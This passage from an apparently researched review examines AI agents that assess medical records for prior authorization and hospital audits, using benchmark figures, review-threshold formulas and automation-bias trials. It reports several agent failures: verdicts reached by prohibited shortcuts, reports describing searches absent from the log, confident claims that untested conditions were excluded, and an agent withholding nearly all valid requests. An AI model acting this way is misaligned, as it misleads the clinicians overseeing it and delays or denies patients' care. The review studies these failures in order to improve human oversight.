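| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 86.9 | 74.4 | 44.3 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 97.1 | 76.8 | 58.1 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 0.194 |
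| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 90.3 | 60.4 | 40.7 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9 | 60.0 | 89.3 | 79.0 | 61.4 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 0.262 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 77.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 10.5 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 93.0 | 73.2 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 0.187 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1% across the 16 systems, but it varied much more between questions. The systems averaged 92% on whether care in a patient's last days had matched the documented goals, and 37% on a question about pneumonia severity. Fourteen systems were best or tied for best on at least one question. A payer therefore can't infer from a system's overall score how well it will handle the payer's policy on epidural injections.

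### Right verdicts by prohibited routes

Prohibited shortcuts included inferring that a patient had a condition from an administrative code alone and treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. A language model acting as judge checked the report and the log for these shortcuts. If the report described a search that was not in the log, the judge relied on the log.

Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when verdicts reached by such shortcuts no longer counted as correct. GPT-5.5 lost about one in sixteen of its correct verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally accurate before this adjustment, but Sol was nearly ten points ahead after it.

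A payer could miss such a shortcut in its own testing. An agent that treats every referral as completed treatment will show high accuracy if most patients in the test attended.

### Citations to the patient's record and to policies

The cited evidence supported between 87% and 97% of the claims about the patient. This is far better than the roughly 70% that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o, though the tasks are very different. Most unsupported claims were ones that the cited evidence could neither confirm nor contradict, and these outnumbered contradicted claims by three to five times. They may also be easier to miss, because a reviewer who follows the citation finds nothing obviously wrong.

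Completeness was a bigger weakness. GPT-5.5 searched 88% of the parts of the record that its cases required, but its reports addressed only 76% of the required findings, so it probably lost some evidence between the search and the report. The systems with the most precise citations weren't the most complete. Claude Opus 5 had the highest finding coverage of all 16 systems but one of the lowest scores for claim precision.

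Chatrath and colleagues attribute the differences in claim precision mainly to the software around the model, because systems that shared the same software scored similarly. But OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's software each ran only that company's own models, so the models' writing styles could explain the pattern equally well. The researchers ran one model with three different programs and found little difference in accuracy, but they did not report claim precision for that comparison.

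Citations to policies were weaker than citations to the patient's record. The cited policy passage supported the claim 47–81% of the time, depending on the system, although the judges sometimes failed to credit passages that matched the claim almost word for word. Systems cited between 40.7% and 70.3% of the policies that governed their cases, and most of the policies they cited were relevant.

The researchers also removed the policy library from five systems on a subset of 148 cases and found no reliable change in accuracy. The systems may have learned these standards in training, or the question may have contained enough of the rule. In either case, a policy citation in the report may not show what produced the verdict. Models are less likely to have learned an insurer's own policies than national guidelines, so removing an insurer's policies could reduce accuracy more.

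### Definite answers without enough evidence

Every system over-committed at a higher rate than it over-abstained. Over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3%, and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a similar tendency reported by McCoy and colleagues in 2025, in which models often settled firmly on one answer when a case was ambiguous.

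The two rates differ more than the numbers of cases behind them. The published percentages imply that 150 of the 750 cases called for abstention. GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer in 58 of these and abstained in 46 of the other 600, where the record supported a definite answer. It abstained 138 times in all, so a third of its abstentions were unnecessary. In prior authorization, an unnecessary "not documented" would mean asking a physician for notes that the payer already has.

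Chatrath and colleagues report that when they revised what the prompts said about ambiguity, the systems recognized roughly three times as many of the ambiguous cases, with no change in overall accuracy. They made this comparison on an earlier version of the benchmark and did not publish the exact figures.

One case shows how a system can go wrong. For an audit question about hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion caused by liver failure, the agent had to confirm or rule out the usual triggers, such as infection or bleeding. The patient had cirrhosis and a moderate amount of fluid in the abdomen. Bacteria can infect this fluid, a condition called spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, and doctors test for it by drawing a sample through a needle. The record showed no such test during the admission, so nobody could tell from it whether the patient had the infection, and the reference verdict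 was "lack of data".

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, twelve "yes" and one "no", with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of the thirteen asserted that peritonitis was excluded, although nobody had done the fluid test needed to exclude it. Checking the report's citations would not reveal that the test was missing.

GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to sound reasoning. It was the only system to flag that a likely cause had not been investigated, but it still answered "no" with 88% confidence. A reader could have found the warning in its full report, but software that passed on only the answer and confidence figure would have omitted it.

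None of the three systems that correctly answered "lack of data" carried out any of the five steps that the clinicians had required. Their confidence levels were 0%, 50% and 95%. The 0% may have meant no confidence in any definite answer, in which case it referred to a different statement from the other two.

The researchers chose this single case as an illustration. Across all 30 patients with the same audit question, the systems averaged 61% accuracy.

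### Confidence and repeated runs

Stated confidence differed more between systems than accuracy did. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right about equally often, but their calibration errors were 0.046 and 0.194. The three Gemini systems had the highest errors, from 0.251 to 0.262, and used only a few distinct confidence values. Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the 16 systems, but it gave 90% confidence to its wrong verdict on the peritonitis case.

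The researchers also ran five systems three times each on the subset of 148 cases, which contained more of the difficult cases that called for abstention. Average accuracy was 61–73%, but the systems were right on all three attempts in only 48–64% of cases. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues found an even larger drop in *PhysicianBench*, another test of agents on health records, where GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on an average run and 28.0% on all three runs.

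In 14–21% of the 148 cases, depending on the system, all three attempts gave the same wrong verdict. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that repeating a question will not reveal these errors, but their figures also show that running an agent three times would help a payer find some other doubtful cases. GPT-5.5 was right 82% of the time when its three runs agreed, but its individual answers were right only about 36% of the time when they didn't all agree.

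Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy stayed at about 72% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while the amount of text it produced rose by 72%.

### Who decided the right answers

The reference verdicts came mostly from other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every case with access to the clinicians' full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference. All three models agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11, where each model had given a different verdict.

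GPT-5.5 therefore helped set the answers to a test on which it came first. It led Claude Opus 5 by only four cases, and its vote could have decided many of the 183 split cases. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped set the answers and finished seventh, so the advantage can't have been very large for every model.

Clinicians checked a sample of 75 cases. In the 70 with a majority verdict, they agreed with it in all 46 unanimous cases but in only 18 of the 24 split ones. If they disagreed at the same rate across all 183 split cases, they would reject about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but disagreement on 6% of cases is enough to make the order of the leading systems unreliable. It is too little to explain why even the best system missed nearly a quarter of the cases.

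The clinicians also worked from the three models' reports and did not search the records themselves. If all three models had missed a scanned letter, the clinician would probably have missed it too, so the perfect agreement on unanimous cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Clinicians' judgments also vary, and in a separate set of 25 cases, two clinicians who reviewed the same material agreed on 80%.

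GPT-5.5 was also the only judge of claim precision and finding coverage. OpenAI's systems scored highest on claim precision, which could reflect the judge's bias toward their style. Chatrath and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 ranked only fourth of the five OpenAI systems on that measure, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward OpenAI's systems as a group. They leave testing with an independent judge to later work.

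Another limitation of the over-commitment rates is that the models that set the reference verdicts had the full criteria, while the systems under test were given only the question. A "no" to the kidney question, for example, requires at least two creatinine measurements within 48 hours of the scan, but the question doesn't mention this. A system that found one normal result and answered "no" would count as over-committed. A payer could avoid some of these errors by giving the agent an explicit standard of proof, such as "a referral alone does not show that treatment took place".

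The cases are also hospital audits, not coverage decisions. The records come from one institution and include detailed intensive care data, whereas a payer often receives a packet of documents that the physician's staff selected. The researchers chose the mix of verdicts, so the share of cases with missing evidence doesn't indicate how common missing evidence is in payers' files. They did not measure human auditors' accuracy on the same work, so the test can't show whether a payer's reviewers would do better or worse than 76%.

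### Newer models and local rules

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) includes several models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since then. It is a narrower test of whether models know Australia's rules on subsidized medicines, medical billing, vaccination and related matters. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions, each with a single checkable answer, and put them to 28 models between July and October 2026.

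Without access to the rules, GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 86.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 83.9%. The lowest score was 51.5%. Scores varied far more than the near-perfect ones that Zhao and colleagues found for guideline knowledge, perhaps because local payment rules change often and appear in fewer texts. Most models rarely declined to answer. GPT-6 Astra Pro declined 0.7% of the questions and answered 6.6% wrongly, while at the other extreme one model answered 47.8% wrongly instead of declining.

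Epstein then repeated the questions with the exact clause of the rule included. Among the questions where this comparison was informative, 684 wrong answers became right, 81 stayed wrong and 26 right answers became wrong. Every model now answered at least 90% correctly. This supports giving an agent the current policy text instead of relying on what it learned in training, though a real system would first have to find the right clause.

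Exceptions remained difficult even with the clause. One rule applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied. A payer's agent could make the same mistake with Medicare's exception for patients who can't tolerate conservative care.

One answer in Epstein's key, on preventing a recurrence of rheumatic fever, was out of date because it was based on a 2017 review and the guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current rule and were at first marked wrong. Epstein has corrected that answer, but nobody else has yet reviewed the rest of the key.

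The guideline makes no recommendation either way on five vaccination questions, so the right response was that the evidence is insufficient. The models gave a recommendation anyway in 82% of their answers to these questions. Five questions are too few to show whether the newest models do this less often than the older ones.

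## Which cases should a person review?

An agent that gets a quarter of its cases wrong can still save a payer work, as long as the payer can tell which cases to check. The usual method is a confidence threshold. Software acts on findings at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the consequences of an error against those of declining to decide.

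### Error rate against share automated

*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, defines two numbers for judging a threshold:

share automated = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

error rate = wrong findings at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both the share of answers accepted without review and the error rate among them. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), for example, the model got 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, the error rate was 2.6%. The most confident 35%, or 427 answers, contained no errors, though the true error rate for such answers could plausibly be as high as about 0.7%.

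Agents reading hospital records do much worse. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied thresholds to the confidence that the 16 systems described earlier stated in their reports on the 750 hospital audits. Even for the half of its verdicts that each system was most confident in, accuracy ranged from only 74.5% for the weakest system to 83.7% for the best.

They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Nobody actually reviewed the cases below the threshold, so they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right:

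overall accuracy = share automated × accuracy of automated cases + share reviewed × 0.90

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a target of 76% overall accuracy with a safety margin, Sonnet 5 needed a person to review 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Even so, the published figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were wrong.

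Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds. It could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Real reviewers could also do worse than the assumed 90% on low-confidence cases, which may be harder than average.

### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose a finding has probability *p* of being right, a wrong decision costs *C*, a review costs *r*, and reviewers catch a share *s* of errors. Acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. With review, the expected cost is *r* plus the cost of the errors that reviewers miss, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*C*. Review pays when

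*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*C* < (1 − *p*)*C*

which simplifies to

*p* < 1 − *r*/(*sC*)

| Cost of review (*r*) | Cost of a wrong decision (*C*) | Share of errors caught (*s*) | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2,000 | 1 | 0.975 |
| $50 | $10,000 | 1 | 0.995 |
| $50 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

In the last row, where reviewers catch only half of the errors, the formula sends fewer cases to review even though the agent's findings are no more reliable. At a confidence of 0.96, the expected loss from acting without review is 0.04 × $2,000, or $80. A perfect review removes that loss for $50, but a review that catches half of the errors costs $50 and saves only $40. The review threshold therefore drops from 0.975 to 0.95, so errors between those confidence levels go unchecked, and reviewers miss half of the errors below 0.95. A payer that discovers its reviewers miss half of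 the errors should try to improve the reviews before it cuts their number.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a right finding to a wrong one and that the confidence is calibrated. Calibration is hard to verify at such high thresholds. To show that findings scored at 0.995 are right that often, a payer would need to check about 600 of them without finding an error. In the hospital audits, even the most confident half of the verdicts had an accuracy far below 0.975. At these costs, a payer would review nearly everything unless it could identify a much more reliable group of findings.

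### Why approvals and denials differ

A wrongful approval of the injection costs the payer the price of the treatment and exposes the patient to a needless procedure, while a wrongful denial leaves the patient in pain and means the physician has to write an appeal. Little of the harm from a wrongful denial falls on the payer, which saves the price of the injection if nobody appeals. If the payer counted only its own costs, the formula could lead it never to review a denial, so the cost of a wrongful denial has to include the patient's losses. If these bring *C* to $10,000, compared with $2,000 for a wrongful approval, the threshold is 0.995 for denials and 0.975 for approvals.

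Many payers let software approve requests but not deny them, and a clinician reviews any request the software doesn't approve. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress from its Medicaid advisory commission, describes this as the usual design among the interviewed states and insurers that automate decisions. They said it speeds up simple approvals and leaves reviewers more time for complex requests.

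The case for this design is strong. Payers approve most requests, so automating approvals can remove much of the work. Patients and providers appeal few denials, so if denials were automated, many wrongful ones would stand. The main drawback is that the faster route favors patients with complete records. One state official told MACPAC that people on Medicaid may have fewer electronic records than the general population, in which case more of them would have to wait for a reviewer.

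Software that can't deny a request can still lead to more denials. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests on behalf of insurers. Its algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval, then approves it or sends it to nurses and doctors. Former employees said the company could adjust the threshold for sending requests to review. If the company raises the threshold from 75% to 95%, doctors see more requests and deny more of them.

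Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care. Some of the extra denials may have been correct. But former employees said that EviCore adjusted the threshold when it wasn't saving its clients enough money, not to balance the consequences of errors against the expense of review. A payer with either aim could truthfully say, "Our software never denies care." It could provide better evidence of its aim by publishing its threshold, the reason for each change, and how the change affected denials.

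### Three reasons to stop

A low confidence score doesn't show what is wrong, and the right response depends on the cause.

When evidence is missing, as it is for criterion C in the invented case, a clinician who reads the same file can't settle the criterion either. The payer should instead ask the physician for the physiotherapy notes or a discharge letter.

Evidence may also be ambiguous, as when a discharge letter reports "some improvement" but a later note describes continuing trouble at work. Another document may not settle whether conservative care failed, so someone with clinical training has to judge.

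Or the system may have failed, for instance because it couldn't read a scanned attachment or a search timed out. Someone should then open the attachment or run the search again, rather than ask the physician for notes the payer may already have.

Software can separate these by giving each its own outcome. *GLiDE* similarly distinguishes abstention, where the model answers "I don't know", from deferral, where the surrounding software forwards any answer below a confidence threshold. A system can abstain with high confidence. In the invented case, it might be 97% confident that the record does not document C.

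Whether a person should check that finding depends on what the payer does next. If the payer denies the request and a wrongful denial costs $10,000, the threshold is 0.995, so a person should check the finding before the denial. If the payer only asks for the notes, and an unnecessary request costs a total of $40 for everyone involved, a $50 review costs more than the mistake it could prevent, whatever the confidence level. The software can send that request on its own, unless waiting for the reply would seriously delay the patient's care.

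One state in MACPAC's interviews has a system that automatically denies incomplete requests and gives the provider the reason. This is close to asking for the missing document, but the system directs the provider to submit the request again.

### Agents that should have stopped

Agents that prepare authorization requests for medical practices also need to withhold a request when the patient's record is deficient. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Halt*, tested whether agents do this, using a simulated payer website and 836 synthetic patient records. The requests were for exome sequencing, which reads the small part of a patient's DNA that codes for proteins, or genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95% of their tasks but almost never withheld a deficient request. Yet when the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro about the records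 directly, without the website, it identified 91% of the problems.

*AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) used a harder test. Of its 180 cases, 39 are valid requests and 141 are deficient, with 23 kinds of deficiency. For example, a required provider number is missing, a specimen's collection date precedes the patient's birth, or an earlier test has already found the cause of the illness. The agent succeeds if it submits the form for a valid request with every field correct, or stops on a deficient request and gives the correct reason.

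Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped for the correct reason in 64% of the deficient cases, much more often than in the earlier results, but it also withheld 38 of the 39 valid requests. An agent that stops almost every time will catch most deficient requests, so a payer or practice has to measure unnecessary stops as well. Arora and Liu suspect that unannounced updates to commercial models caused the change. A simpler explanation is that they tested a newer model on harder cases.

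They also had a coding agent adjust the Gemini agent's instructions, model and software, using 20 practice cases. The best resulting agent submitted 37 of the 39 valid requests, though only 10 were perfect, and stopped for the correct reason in 74.5% of the deficient cases. It cost about 3 cents per case, compared with 93 cents for the original. But the other two agents produced by the same procedure submitted only 18 and 2 of the valid requests. A practice would have to test each new version of its agent, even if it had built every version the same way.

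### One company's account of removing review

RISA Labs, whose 2024 pipeline is described earlier, now lets some cancer-drug orders proceed without a person checking them. *Can Oncology Workflows Run Without Human Touch?* (Shankhdhar, 2026), a talk by one of its engineers, describes how the company selects those orders. The company first had a language model read the patient's notes and decide whether each drug needed authorization, already had it, or didn't need it. The notes were sometimes incomplete and the model's answers varied, so people still had to check the answers.

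RISA then added other sources. If the notes and an earlier authorization letter both show that a drug is authorized, the order can skip review. The company checks drugs that don't need authorization against a database of payers' rules, which records the period each rule covers. For drugs that need authorization, an agent answers the payer's clinical questions, lists evidence for and against, and refers the case to a person if the evidence is insufficient.

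Requiring two sources to agree is sensible, though it adds little if one was copied from the other. Shankhdhar reports that the share of orders without human review is growing, but gives no figure for that share, the confidence threshold or the error rate, so the talk is not evidence that the design is safe.

### Confidence from past corrections

Clinicians' past corrections can provide a better confidence level than the one the model states. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. A line of therapy is one stage of cancer treatment, and each time a patient's drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has begun. GPT-5-mini made this decision for 780 treatment changes in 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and disagreed with the clinicians on 56.

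The errors clustered in a few kinds of change. Changes involving high-dose chemotherapy with a stem cell transplant made up 9% of all changes but 34% of the errors. The method therefore groups similar changes into patterns and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model on each pattern.

For a given pattern, let *n* be the number of changes that clinicians have reviewed and *a* the number they judged to be new lines. The method estimates the rate of new lines as

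*r* = (*a* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

(This *r* is a rate, not the cost of review.) If the model decides that a new line has begun, its starting probability of error is π = 1 − *r*. If it decides that the old line continues, π = *r*. The method then looks at the *m* past decisions of the same type on that pattern, of which clinicians overturned *e*:

probability of error = (*e* + 4π) ÷ (*m* + 4)

This is a Beta-binomial update. The starting estimate counts as much as four reviewed decisions, so it matters a lot at first and less as reviews accumulate.

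Suppose clinicians have reviewed eight changes of one pattern and judged six to be new lines. Then *r* is 7/10 and π for a "new line" decision is 0.30. If six of the model's eight decisions were "new line" and clinicians overturned one of those six, the probability of error is (1 + 1.2) ÷ 10, or 0.22, and the confidence is 0.78. The confidence rises to 0.81 if a clinician then confirms another "new line" decision, and falls to 0.69 if the clinician overturns it.

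The system scores each patient by multiplying the confidences for all of that patient's changes, which assumes that errors are independent. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores. The system then updates its counts and adds the clinicians' decisions to the model's instructions as examples.

Oni and colleagues simulated this process on 100 overlapping groups of 100 patients drawn from the 136. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before unreviewed patients with an error made up at most 5% of the group.

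| How the next patients are chosen | Share reviewed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on corrections | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model's stated confidence was less useful because the model rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10. The correction-based score was also much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.058, compared with 0.278 for stated confidence.

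In real use, a team wouldn't know the true error and would have to rely on the method's own estimate. That estimate typically reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, when the true error was 2.1%. An estimate based on the model's stated confidence didn't reach 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84%. The method still saves a lot of work, but a team should plan to review 56% of patients rather than 44.6%.

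A payer could use the same approach for criterion C. If reviewers keep overturning "met" when the only evidence is a referral, the confidence for that pattern will fall, even if the model reports high confidence. But the method also learns the reviewers' habitual mistakes. The evidence covers only one disease and 136 patients, and the simulation treated the clinicians' decisions as correct.

### Random audits of confident cases

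Reviewing only low-confidence cases leaves confident errors undiscovered. As *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out, a wrong but definite answer gives the software no signal to send the case to a physician. Approval-only automation makes these errors even harder to discover, because patients and physicians don't appeal approvals. If an agent counts every physiotherapy referral as completed physiotherapy and reports C as met with 98% confidence, the payer could approve such requests for years without noticing.

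The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that the software handled alone. Suppose a payer automatically approves 10,000 requests a month and 2% of the approvals are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about six errors, from which the payer could estimate that the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. At $50 per review, the audit would cost $15,000, compared with $500,000 for reviewing every approval.

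The sample has to be random. If another model picks the cases that look suspicious, it may miss the same errors as the first model. Auditors should also read the whole file and reach their own finding before they see the agent's. A payer that wants reliable figures for a rare treatment or a small group of patients will need to sample more of those cases.

The results can also correct the confidence scores, which would otherwise depend on the low-confidence cases that people happened to review. None of the people MACPAC interviewed reported developing measures specifically to assess how well automated prior authorization tools perform.

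An audit of the file can't find notes that a clinic never sent, so the auditor should also ask the clinic for any missing notes in a few of the sampled cases.

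## Do citations and confidence levels help reviewers catch errors?

Sending the right cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches the errors in them. Citations could help reviewers catch more of these errors by making claims quicker to check, and confidence levels could help by showing which claims to check first.

Citations and confidence levels could help reviewers catch errors, but they could also make reviewers catch fewer by making a wrong finding look as if somebody has already checked it. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes in the same group of people.

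### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, the first ten suggestions were right; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

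In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians catch its errors. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

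Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations did not reduce this drop, even though they showed the model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

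### Wrong advice from a language model

That study used image-based explanations, whereas a language model writes its reasons in sentences that any clinician can read. But training clinicians to read those reasons critically doesn't seem to be enough for them to catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

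After adjustment, that group's diagnostic reasoning score was 14.0 points lower than the other group's, and its leading diagnosis was correct 18.3 percentage points less often. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the other three cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

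However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from physicians missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by wrong advice. The mammogram experiment has the same weakness. The 2023 vignette study compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice, so its 11.3-point fall is better evidence that bad advice is worse than none.

Results were more favorable in trials that left the AI's advice unaltered. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two such trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, a result also reported in *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025). *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported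 clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements without a basis in the case, in 6.5% of the model's responses. The cardiologists usually identified them, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it could exclude errors that none of them noticed.

Physicians in real clinics may also be less suggestible than volunteers in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would have caught a wrong one, since the trial included no deliberately wrong assessments.

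### Explanations and sources pull in different directions

Most medical trials test a whole tool. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately, though with 308 members of the US public instead of clinicians. Participants answered yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. Each question came with a right or wrong AI answer, shown alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The table gives the percentage of participants' final answers that were right.

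| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When people saw both an explanation and sources, as payer software typically shows, they rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than when they saw the answer alone.

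Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one on any of their four questions with sources. On questions where participants opened a source, they were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they didn't, and spent 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference in accuracy to opening them.

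In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Highlighting the facts behind each answer made the students nearly 25% faster, but also more inclined to believe the answer.

### Physicians reading citations

The closest medical study is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the guideline or textbook passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

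With assistance, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The benefit is large, and any risks should be weighed against it.

The risks appeared when the physician and CORA disagreed. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they judged that at least one passage supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no passage supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did.

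So an apparently supportive citation helped physicians correct their own errors but also led them to abandon correct answers. Chanda and colleagues caution that this rests on 48 decisions and that they did not control which citations looked supportive. Another possible explanation is that physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer read the passages more generously, since they rated them after seeing the answer. The ratings would then be partly a result of the persuasion. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations.

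Kim and colleagues found that sources protected people from wrong answers, which seems to conflict with this. The results probably differ because of what people found when they read the sources. Kim's links led mostly to accurate pages, which would contradict a wrong answer. CORA cited passages it had retrieved for the question and used to write its answer, so a passage on the right disease could easily seem to support that answer even if it was wrong. An agent that picks its own evidence from a patient's file is more like CORA.

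The figures also help explain why trials of AI advice report such different average results. Physicians switched to the AI's answer in 64% of cases where only the AI was right, and in 35% of cases where only the physician was right. At those rates, advice would raise accuracy as long as the first kind of case were more than about 0.55 times as common as the second. This study had 171 cases of the first kind and 48 of the second. The same behavior with a much worse system, or with much better reviewers, would lower accuracy.

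People's opinion of citations is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, includes a trial by Carl and colleagues of a urology assistant that cites its sources. The assistant scored 84% for verifiability, against 35% for ChatGPT, and physicians trusted it more. It was also more often correct, so the extra trust may have been deserved. But Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust.

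### Displayed confidence and withheld advice

Far fewer trials have tested confidence levels. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports one with 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. They worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

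This is encouraging, but the score was an average from three models of different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so it was a separate check on the advice. A model's stated confidence often hardly varies between right and wrong findings, so it might not have helped. The trial also gave both cues to the same group, so the light may account for all of the improvement or very little of it. And half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be in ordinary use.

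Kim and colleagues review earlier experiments that marked the uncertain parts of an answer or expressed the uncertainty in words. Only some of these formats helped people rely on the model appropriately, so a payer can't assume that "medium confidence" in a grey box will have the same effect as the traffic light in the trial.

A system could go further and hide its least reliable predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. When the system withheld a prediction about a cause, the clinician saw the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the predictions that the system withheld from one group and showed to the other. Nearly nine in ten of these predictions were wrong.

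| | Treatment decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
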